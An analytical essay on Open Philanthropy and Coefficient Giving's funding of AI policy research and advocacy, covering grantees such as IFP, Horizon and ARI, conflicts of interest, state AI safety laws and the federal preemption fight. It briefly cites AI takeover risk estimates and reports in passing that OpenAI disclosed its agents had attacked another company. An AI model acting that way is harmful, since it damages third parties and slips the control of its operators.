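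The essay also cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if companies and governments try no harder than they do today, and at about 19 per cent under a strong, enforced international agreement, up from his earlier estimate of 7 per cent for the latter. By these estimates, political success could greatly reduce the risk, but they don't measure how much a grant to a lobbying group would improve the chance of that success.

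The third worry is that weak groups will use up lawmakers' limited attention. CAIP's director estimated that the average congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he was right, one of CAIP's half-hour meetings could use all of that time and leave none for a better group.

Critics reply that a meeting can also create interest. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, spent half an hour at CAIP's demonstration of AI risks and later attended other AI safety events. The CeSIA essay adds that people rarely change their minds after one conversation and need to hear the same message from several independent sources. It cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It therefore asks funders to stop rejecting groups on the grounds that another group already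 does similar work.

The study was about voters, and legislative staff may respond differently. The argument for repetition is still plausible if each group is competent, but it gives a funder little reason to support a group whose competence it doubts. Even people who blamed CAIP for its own closure did not claim that it had done more harm than good, so the main issue was whether funding CAIP was a good enough use of scarce money.

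A funder might also prefer to wait until a crisis gets lawmakers' attention. Green-Lowe thought this approach had already failed once. When Congress suddenly became interested in AI in spring 2023, he wrote, the AI safety movement had neither a concrete proposal nor a network to promote one. The head of CeSIA reports that in his meetings in 2026, Anthropic's powerful Mythos model made officials more interested in cyber attacks but hardly more interested in the risk of losing control of AI. These are the impressions of two people who wanted money for advocacy, and the head of CeSIA tells readers to discount his view for that reason. But they give a funder that expects a crisis some reason to pay for preparation beforehand.

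According to the essay, Asya Bergal, who works for the funder, Coefficient Giving, has argued that many people who join research organisations would do more good by training and recruiting others for the field. She therefore agreed that research was not always the best use of talent, but she did not recommend lobbying instead.

### Did it avoid right-of-centre groups?

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, for policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety. Open Philanthropy later gave the think tank a $423,500 exit grant for the same work, probably in 2024, and did not explain why it was ending its support.

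These grants belong in the broad count of AI advocacy because their descriptions mention advocacy. They raise the total for 2023 to 2025 from $8.1 million to about $9.1 million. Known research grants in those years come to about $34.5 million, still almost four times as much. For 2023 and 2024 alone, the difference is smaller, with $7.9 million for research and about $4.3 million for advocacy. The first FAI grant is the earliest AI advocacy grant with a known month. It came two months after Muehlhauser published his twelve policy ideas.

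Some people suspected Open Philanthropy had stopped funding groups on the American right. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, of the AI safety nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, blamed Dustin Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation from about mid-2023 or early 2024. He said projects then had to pose an obviously low risk to that reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Habryka also had a stake in the dispute, since he said Lightcone had lost its Good Ventures funding.

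Open Philanthropy's history does not support the strongest form of the claim, that it would not fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. It had made three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots. In 2021 it had also funded criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union, which organises a major annual conference for conservatives. But none of this money was for AI, and the American Conservative Union grant came before the change that Habryka described.

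Open Philanthropy confirmed a narrower version of the critics' claim in a reply on Muehlhauser's forum page, *lukeprog's quick takes*. It said Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. It described the boundaries as fuzzy but said the critics' claim went much too far. Good Ventures later agreed to consider a wider range of such grants, case by case.

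The restriction was therefore real, but it did not cover the whole American right. It may explain why FAI's funding ended, though no published evidence confirms this. FAI's performance or a change in the funder's priorities could also explain the exit grant.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's page criticized the vague boundaries. The commenter accepted that donors may decline work that conflicts with their values, but argued that such a dominant funder should say clearly what it will not support. Someone who knows that Good Ventures will not fund a certain kind of work might choose to earn money and donate to it instead of taking a job in it. When Coefficient Giving ran its open call, it welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum and could pass them to other donors, so a refusal by Good Ventures no longer had to be final.

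### Pause campaigns

Open Philanthropy's published grants include none to PauseAI US, which organises volunteers and lobbies for a global treaty against building superintelligence until people know how to control it. The published grants don't show why. The group may have been turned down or may never have applied. CAIP chose not to campaign for a pause because, Green-Lowe wrote, congressional staff usually met the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. Open Philanthropy may have had similar doubts, but there is no public evidence that it refused to fund pause campaigns for that reason.

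## How did grantees adapt?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the grantee with the most informative accounts, did not turn into a lobbying group after 2023. It set up its advocacy arm a year before the Action Fund's known grants to that arm, IFP Action, which still held most of the money at the end of 2024. Other grantees stressed their independence, named their donors or refused money from companies. It is often unclear when they adopted these policies, so they may not have been responding to criticism of Open Philanthropy.

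### How IFP and IFP Action divide the work

A charity and its linked 501(c)(4) organisation can share staff and offices, but the 501(c)(4) should pay its share of the costs so that tax-deductible donations to the charity don't subsidise unlimited lobbying.

IFP Action's tax return for 2024, reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq, shows how small such an affiliate can be. IFP Action had no employees and shared IFP's address, staff and all five directors. Its leaders, Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, reported working 40 hours a week for the charity and five for the affiliate. The table below compares the two organizations, using IFP's return, also from Siviq.

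| 2024 | Institute for Progress | IFP Action |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) |
| Employees | 16 | None |
| New contributions | $949,304 | None |
| Total spending | $3,597,698 | $180,929 |
| Direct lobbying | $46,130 | Not listed separately |
| Outside government relations work | Not listed separately | $107,500 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $3,658,868 | $1,211,645 |

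IFP's return lists $46,130 both as lobbying spending and as income from "shared services", and IFP Action's return lists the same amount as professional fees. Most likely, IFP's staff did the lobbying and IFP billed its affiliate for their time. IFP Action had not yet paid at the end of the year, when it owed IFP $92,376. That is within a dollar of the 2024 charge of $46,130 plus a $46,245 correction for earlier years.

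The legal limit on lobbying was not a practical obstacle. IFP had chosen the expenditure test, which allowed it $329,885 in 2024, and it used 14 per cent of that. Even if IFP had paid for all of the affiliate's government relations work as well, the total would have been:

$46,130 + $107,500 = $153,630

That is less than half the limit. The affiliate would let IFP run a much larger campaign, but IFP could legally have done all of this work itself.

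IFP Action also predates Open Philanthropy's advocacy money. It began in 2022 and spent about $400,000 that year. In 2023 it received $1,541,660, exactly the sum of its two grants from the Action Fund, but it spent only $212,136 that year and even less in 2024. Over the same two years, the charity's annual spending tripled from $1.2 million to $3.6 million. IFP Action may have been saving for a later campaign, but through 2024 the growth was in the charity, which does mostly research.

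IFP Action's lobbying registrations do not mention AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by IFP Action* lists visas for science and technology workers as the subject. A registration by the lobbying firm Ridge Path Strategies, effective from March 2026, covers high-skilled labour and visa policies. Visas for AI researchers could count as AI policy, and the affiliate may have done other work on AI, since staff who lobby only occasionally need not register. But these filings give no evidence that the AI policy grant paid for a campaign to regulate AI companies.

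### Did research institutions move closer to legislation?

CSET remained a research institution. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described CSET as almost entirely dependent on Open Philanthropy's funding. CSET's spokesperson confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, but said CSET had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. She added that some of its researchers emphasised present harms as well as long-term risks.

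CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to a Senate panel about long-term risks from AI. CSET was founded to advise the government, so this role was not new. Politico did not report that CSET campaigned for a bill.

There is less evidence about GovAI. Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions mention research, training and general support both before and after 2023, but they don't show whether GovAI's publications began to focus more on particular bills. The Action Fund's 2024 grant to GovAI's US organisation could lawfully have paid for lobbying, but it was for general support, so it doesn't show a change either.

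The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes no institutional positions on policy, but its researchers can take their own. Open Philanthropy funded the work of one of them, Paul Scharre, in 2020, and he later argued for licensing advanced AI.

In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. Its president, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to a House committee.

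Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research in the same month. RAND said the money did not influence its recommendations, and the timing alone can't show that it did. But the proposal came two months before the earliest AI advocacy grant with a known month, so a researcher at a funded think tank was already promoting specific rules to congressional staff by then. The RAND grant raises the known total for AI policy research from 2023 to 2025 to about $40 million, more than four times the broad count for advocacy.

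### How dependent were grantees on one funder?

Open Philanthropy gave IFP founding support and remained by far its largest known donor. This isn't clear from IFP's return for 2024 alone, which lists less than $1 million in contributions, apparently because IFP had recorded a three-year grant in full the year before.

The size of that grant can be worked out. Open Philanthropy describes three general support grants to IFP, totalling $9,341,660 over three years. Two of them seem to be the Action Fund's grants to IFP Action, which leaves:

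$9,341,660 − $1,541,660 = $7,800,000

IFP's accounts are consistent with a grant of that size, paid in three instalments of $2.6 million. Donors still owed IFP about $5.2 million at the end of 2023 and exactly $2.6 million a year later. If this is right, Open Philanthropy supplied 95 per cent of IFP's contributions in 2023. The money came from Open Philanthropy's innovation policy programme, so it does not belong in the AI totals.

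Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records an earlier grant of $2,215,000, which brings the total since 2021 to just over $10 million. The table also includes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical skills in government. The Horizon figures come from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

| Recipient | Period | Contributions or grants | From Open Philanthropy | Share |
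|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP Action | 2023 | $1,541,660 | $1,541,660 | 100% |
| Institute for Progress | 2021–2024 | $13,592,305 | About $10,015,000 | About 74% |
| Horizon | 2022–2024 | $30.1 million | At least $11,837,990 | At least 39% |

Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's funding is a minimum because another $14 million came from two sponsors of donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The tax data do not identify the donors behind those payments. If Open Philanthropy recommended the payments from both sponsors, its share was about 86 per cent.

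The Institute for Progress (IFP) had other donors from the start. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists $480,000 from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, along with gifts from FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. IFP later named the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation as donors alongside Open Philanthropy. It accepts no money from companies or foreign governments. Most of its support is unrestricted, so it can change its plans without asking a donor, but it would still have to cut its work sharply if its largest donor left.

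IAPS, which received the largest AI policy research grant of 2025, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, allied governments and individuals as donors besides Open Philanthropy, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. It does not give their shares. The campaign group Encode names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters.

Anthropic's co-founders may become a large new source of money for AI policy groups. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $37.8 billion, assuming that Anthropic goes public at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. A group that replaced Coefficient Giving with these donors would depend less on Moskovitz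 and Tuna, but more on people whose wealth comes from a company it may want regulated.

In *The Flood*, the policy writer Leicht warns that such money could do harm if it reaches only the handful of AI safety advocacy groups now working in Washington, because concentrated, visible spending provokes opponents and existing groups have reason to guard their position. He recommends building a wider range of organisations first. The groups would then depend less on one strategy, though they might still share the same donors.

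### The Horizon fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows in 2022, when Horizon's founders were still running the programme as Open Philanthropy consultants. Politico's 2023 article found that by October of that year, more than a dozen AI fellows with salaries funded by Open Philanthropy were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

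Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, led AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had proposed licences for AI developers. Other current and former fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments and for two congressional committees important to AI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the fellows' salaries.

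Politico had less evidence that the fellows had changed any legislation. An Open Philanthropy web page listed drafting bills among the fellows' future tasks, and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Politico did not identify any wording that a fellow had written or changed. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips and science. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

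Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy. The researchers Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that attention to human extinction would leave Congress less time for present harms such as bias and misinformation.

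A few days later in Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) overstated the secrecy by describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website, and Open Philanthropy had published a description of the programme. Still, an office that knew Horizon paid its fellow might not have known who funded Horizon.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy’s interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy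 welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

Horizon had removed that wording from its fellowship page by the time the article appeared. The reason is unknown, but the change cannot have been a response to the article's publication because it came first.

Six weeks later, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot described further safeguards. Fellows and their host offices choose each other and decide what the fellows work on, and Horizon takes no policy positions. It refuses money from donors who seem to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. He did not say when Horizon adopted this rule. He also said he had always planned to make Horizon a separate organisation with several funders, so its separation from Open Philanthropy was not a reaction to criticism.

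The rule stops a donor from buying a particular outcome, but a donor may not need to ask for one. If Open Philanthropy believed that officials who understand AI are more likely to take its dangers seriously, it could expect the fellowship to help its cause without influencing any placements. Ordinary fieldbuilding works the same way, and it doesn't make the fellows Open Philanthropy's lobbyists.

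Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon now had to raise money widely, and the Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The need was not urgent, since Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit and Good Ventures' 2023 grant would have covered more than four such years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* also presents Horizon to other funders, and reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

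According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon accepts no corporate or government money. But Politico later reported that Horizon had helped fund another congressional AI fellowship, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which received about 35 per cent of its money from five AI companies. The association said the companies could not choose the fellows or their offices.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

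Politico also described Open Philanthropy's links with two leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member.

Levine said that the grant supported safety work and bought no shares. Forbes India also reports that neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy has no investment that could rise in value if a law helped OpenAI, so the possible conflict is about relationships and past judgement.

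Moskovitz had an investment in Anthropic. In 2025, he and Tuna moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, giving up any significant personal profit. But their philanthropy still has an interest in Anthropic's success, because a rise in the company's value would mean more money for the causes they support.

Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Karnofsky was still Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy in October 2023, so he worked there when it made its first AI advocacy grants. Politico did not report that he had steered any grant in Anthropic's favour. He now works at Anthropic and is no longer a funder, but critics can cite his move as an example of staff moving between the two organisations.

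Grantees are also linked to one another. IFP's three outside directors include Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists and Zachary Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation. In 2023 Open Philanthropy funded AI policy work at both groups and at IFP Action. Matt Clancy, an Open Philanthropy researcher, was also an unpaid or part-time outside fellow at IFP. IFP's former co-director, Watney, now oversees US AI policy at Coefficient Giving. Such overlaps are common among Washington think tanks and don't prove that the groups agree on AI, but Watney would face an obvious conflict of interest if he had to decide on a new grant to IFP.

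### Did the advocacy serve AI companies?

Raji mainly argued that licences would protect the largest companies from competition, because only they could afford to comply. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Many experts disagreed with him.

Much depends on who has to comply. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $1 billion would pay 1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $20 million would pay half. If the rule covers only models that the start-up cannot afford to build, the start-up would pay nothing until it grew large enough to compete, which is the stage that matters most to Raji's argument.

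The companies disagreed about licensing in 2023. Altman urged Congress to require licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June because the idea "looks like picking winners". In April, Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board, had included licences among his tentative policy ideas, so on this issue he was not simply repeating Anthropic's position.

Grantees have also criticised groups close to the companies. Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of Transformer, an AI policy news outlet. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* attacked Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards. The organisation's only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, but it had passed at least $5.5 million from other, unnamed donors to super PACs, which may spend without limit on election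 advertising. The article is modest evidence of independence, since criticising a company's ally harms the company less than a strict law would.

Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes Leading the Future as an industry group that spends millions against candidates who support AI regulation. If regulation mainly protected the largest companies, industry donors would have less reason to oppose it. The claim that it protects Anthropic is more plausible, since Anthropic pays for some of the campaigning in favor of regulation. Anthropic and safety groups may share some interests without either working for the other.

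### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 criticism came from the White House as well as from researchers and journalists. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused effective altruism of preferring "shrimp over families". Open Philanthropy had long been associated with the movement, which promotes evidence-based giving. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, called organisations tied to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for tougher AI rules.

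These critics treat a broad movement as one organisation. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI development. It pointed to shared donors and former employers, and to Encode's help with an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. But the two Encode donors it named are separate from Coefficient Giving, and the letter came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company. Groups that respond quickly to an event may well be coordinating, but that doesn't show they planned the campaign beforehand.

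Others mapped the movement's funding. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* starts with the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026 and presents the calls for a slowdown that followed as the work of a network. A map of grants can show who paid whom, but not whether a grantee changed its views to get the money or was funded because it already held them.

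Industry-funded groups have used less open methods. According to Obsolete, marketing agencies working for Build American AI, the nonprofit sister of Leading the Future, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future said a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and no longer worked for the group. These campaigns targeted the industry's critics in general, and nothing links them specifically to Coefficient Giving's grantees.

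The movement responded to AFP by trying to explain itself better. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes misunderstood them. Before the latest attacks, Sam Anschell, a Coefficient Giving employee, had advised nonprofits to prepare for more media attention if Anthropic's staff began donating on a large scale.

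Grantees still vary in how much they disclose about their funders. Transformer states in its articles that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and IFP names four of its donors, but IFP Action's public tax return names none. Outsiders can trace IFP Action's money to the Action Fund only because the Action Fund must list its larger grants to US organisations in its own return.

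## What did the advocacy achieve?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which received Open Philanthropy's largest known AI advocacy grant, helped organise opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but so many other groups and officials opposed it that ARI's effect is hard to identify. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted AI safety laws. None of the organisations that sponsored California's law is known to have received an AI policy grant from Open Philanthropy, and there is little evidence that grantees shaped the other two laws.

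### The bills and their backers

The last column covers only groups with a known Open Philanthropy grant for AI advocacy. "None shown" doesn't rule out a role, since a group can lobby for a bill without being publicly listed as a supporter.

| Measure | Main duty or prohibition | Status in late 2026 | Advocacy grantee with a known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety measures before training; no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Vetoed in 2024 | None shown |
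| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | In force | None shown |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | None shown |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Law; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None shown |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement of state AI laws for ten years | Removed by the Senate | ARI, against |
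| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Federal safety duties; limits on state laws about AI development | Not passed | ARI, against the limits on states |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the state bills. It covered AI models that used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill also required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), which compares that bill with SB 1047, a developer whose model caused harm could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

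Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. Encode, a campaign group, claims a "key role" in developing the bill. Neither Encode nor another sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (a separate body from the charity that Open Philanthropy funded), is known to have received an Open Philanthropy grant.

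Newsom signed the second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

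In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by helping to develop it and working to get it passed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. None has a known AI policy grant from Open Philanthropy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief strategy officer complained that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding, but incomplete disclosure isn't evidence of a link to any particular donor.

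The committee's register of supporters has 56 entries, including Encode under three names. ARI, IFP Action, GovAI, CSET and RAND aren't on it. The University of California is on the register, and Open Philanthropy had funded AI governance work at UCLA's law school in 2017. But the university had a more obvious reason to support SB 53, which provided for a public computing cluster that it might host. The register also includes technical research groups such as Redwood Research, but a grant for technical research would not show that a donor had paid for a group's position on the bill.

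The register is an imperfect guide to which groups were active. It still listed the Center for AI Policy in September 2025, months after the group ran out of money. The committee also warned that some organisations might not have updated their positions after the latest amendments.

Those amendments weakened the bill considerably. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
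- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The sponsors got a law, but without some of the provisions that would have made it easier to enforce. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that, according to Encode, the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

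The Senate's votes are little help in judging the sponsors' influence. Senators passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 8 on the final version that September. In May the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. In July its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added a requirement to publish safety plans, so the drop in support doesn't mean senators changed their minds about the same text.

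New York's RAISE Act also requires a safety plan and incident reports, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

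Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. The audits and the duty to have a plan do not start until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

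The Secure AI Project supported SB 315, but again there is no known grant. The final votes were 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a less reliable source than the legislature's own records. With margins that large, any decisive lobbying must have happened earlier, while lawmakers were still choosing what to put in the bill.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are similar and developers release the same models in every state. The AI companies still wanted Congress to replace them with a single federal law. That dispute involved the only group with both a large known advocacy grant and a documented campaign.

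### ARI's campaign against the federal ban

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. ARI wanted the Senate to remove this provision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worked through state lawmakers, who stood to lose their power to regulate AI. In early June, it helped organise a letter to Congress from 260 of them. By its count, 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent signed. The lead Republican was Brandon Guffey of the South Carolina House, and the lead Democrat was Liz Larson, the minority leader in the South Dakota Senate. The even split mattered more than the total because Republicans controlled Congress and could easily have ignored a letter signed mostly by Democrats.

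ARI organised the letter with Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Some of these groups work mainly on children's online safety and brought in people who had little interest in catastrophic risk.

Other coalitions were campaigning separately. The Leadership Conference, which represents more than 240 civil and human rights groups, sent senators a letter with over 50 signatures. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that civil rights groups argued the ban could lead to false arrests by ending state rules on testing facial recognition. Demand Progress (2025) published another letter, which rejected any compromise because "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable". The Republican governors of 17 states also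 wrote to the Senate.

Business groups campaigned for the ban. On 9 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published a letter from associations that supported the full ten-year ban. The associations cited more than 1,000 state and local AI bills that year and argued that conflicting rules would limit AI products even in states that passed no law.

The ban also faced a procedural problem. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill with a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule lets senators challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget. Supporters therefore tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would affect spending. At the end of June, Republican Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn released a softer version, to which more than 130 organisations also objected. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and proposed removing the ban, and on 1 July the Senate agreed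 by 99 votes to 1.

### Did ARI make a difference?

Crediting a grant with this result requires showing that the ban would have been more likely to survive without the grant. This can't be tested directly, but it would help to have evidence of the ban's prospects without ARI, the changes ARI had requested to the text, the votes it changed, and the contributions of other groups and donors.

The ban was a real threat, since the House had passed it and the Senate's leaders had kept it in their bill. But it probably had a good chance of failing even without ARI, because governors and state attorneys general from both parties had their own reasons to defend state powers. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* attributes the ban's removal to opposition from lawmakers, governors, consumer advocates and child safety groups, and doesn't single out any organisation.

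The Senate removed the ban, as ARI had asked, but this is weak evidence of ARI's influence because every other opponent had asked for the same thing. Stronger evidence would be a senator adding an exemption that only ARI had proposed, or a staff member confirming that they had used ARI's wording. Green-Lowe's claim that the Center for AI Policy was responsible for edits to draft bills is evidence of this more specific kind, although outsiders cannot check it.

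The vote count is just as hard to interpret. About fifty senators would have had to vote the other way to save the ban, more than anyone could plausibly credit to ARI, but many probably joined the majority only when they could see that the ban was going to lose. The important decisions came earlier, when a few Republicans turned against it, most visibly Blackburn. ARI's case would be much stronger if she or her staff had named the state lawmakers' letter as a reason, but there is no public evidence that they did.

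Other groups also worked on this campaign, and ARI had donors besides Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant to ARI was for general support, so the share that went to this campaign is unknown.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the ban had a 90 per cent chance of failing without ARI and a 92 per cent chance with it:

92% − 90% = 2 percentage points

If half of ARI's effect depended on Open Philanthropy's money, the grant added one percentage point. That could still be a good use of the money, because the ten-year ban in the House bill could have made three later state laws unenforceable. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and the RAISE Act and SB 315 followed. Under the Senate version, a state might have been able to keep its laws by giving up some broadband money. But a difference of one or two points is far too small to detect from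 a single vote.

ARI probably contributed to a broad campaign that succeeded. There is good evidence that it helped organise the letter, because the partner who described its role had little reason to invent it and the signers were public officials. Whether the letter changed the result is unknown.

### The fight resumed in 2026

The victory did not last long. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. By March 2026 Republicans had twice failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to unrelated bills and were preparing a third attempt, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

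A more serious proposal followed on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have prevented states from regulating how companies develop AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. Unlike the 2025 ban, it offered federal duties in return. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes these duties as close to California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk.

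ARI immediately opposed the limits on states. Its president, Brad Carson, said that tying state lawmakers' hands "would be a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. ARI then repeated its 2025 approach by working with Michael Moore, a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts, and Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator in Ohio, on a letter from 203 legislators in 42 states. ARI has described its role in the letter, and Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) confirms it.

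This time Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also tried to pressure Trahan, who co-wrote the bill. ARI says that it and its partners, including Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Encode, collected thousands of petitions from voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. It also held a press conference with union leaders, civil rights campaigners, child safety advocates and legal scholars.

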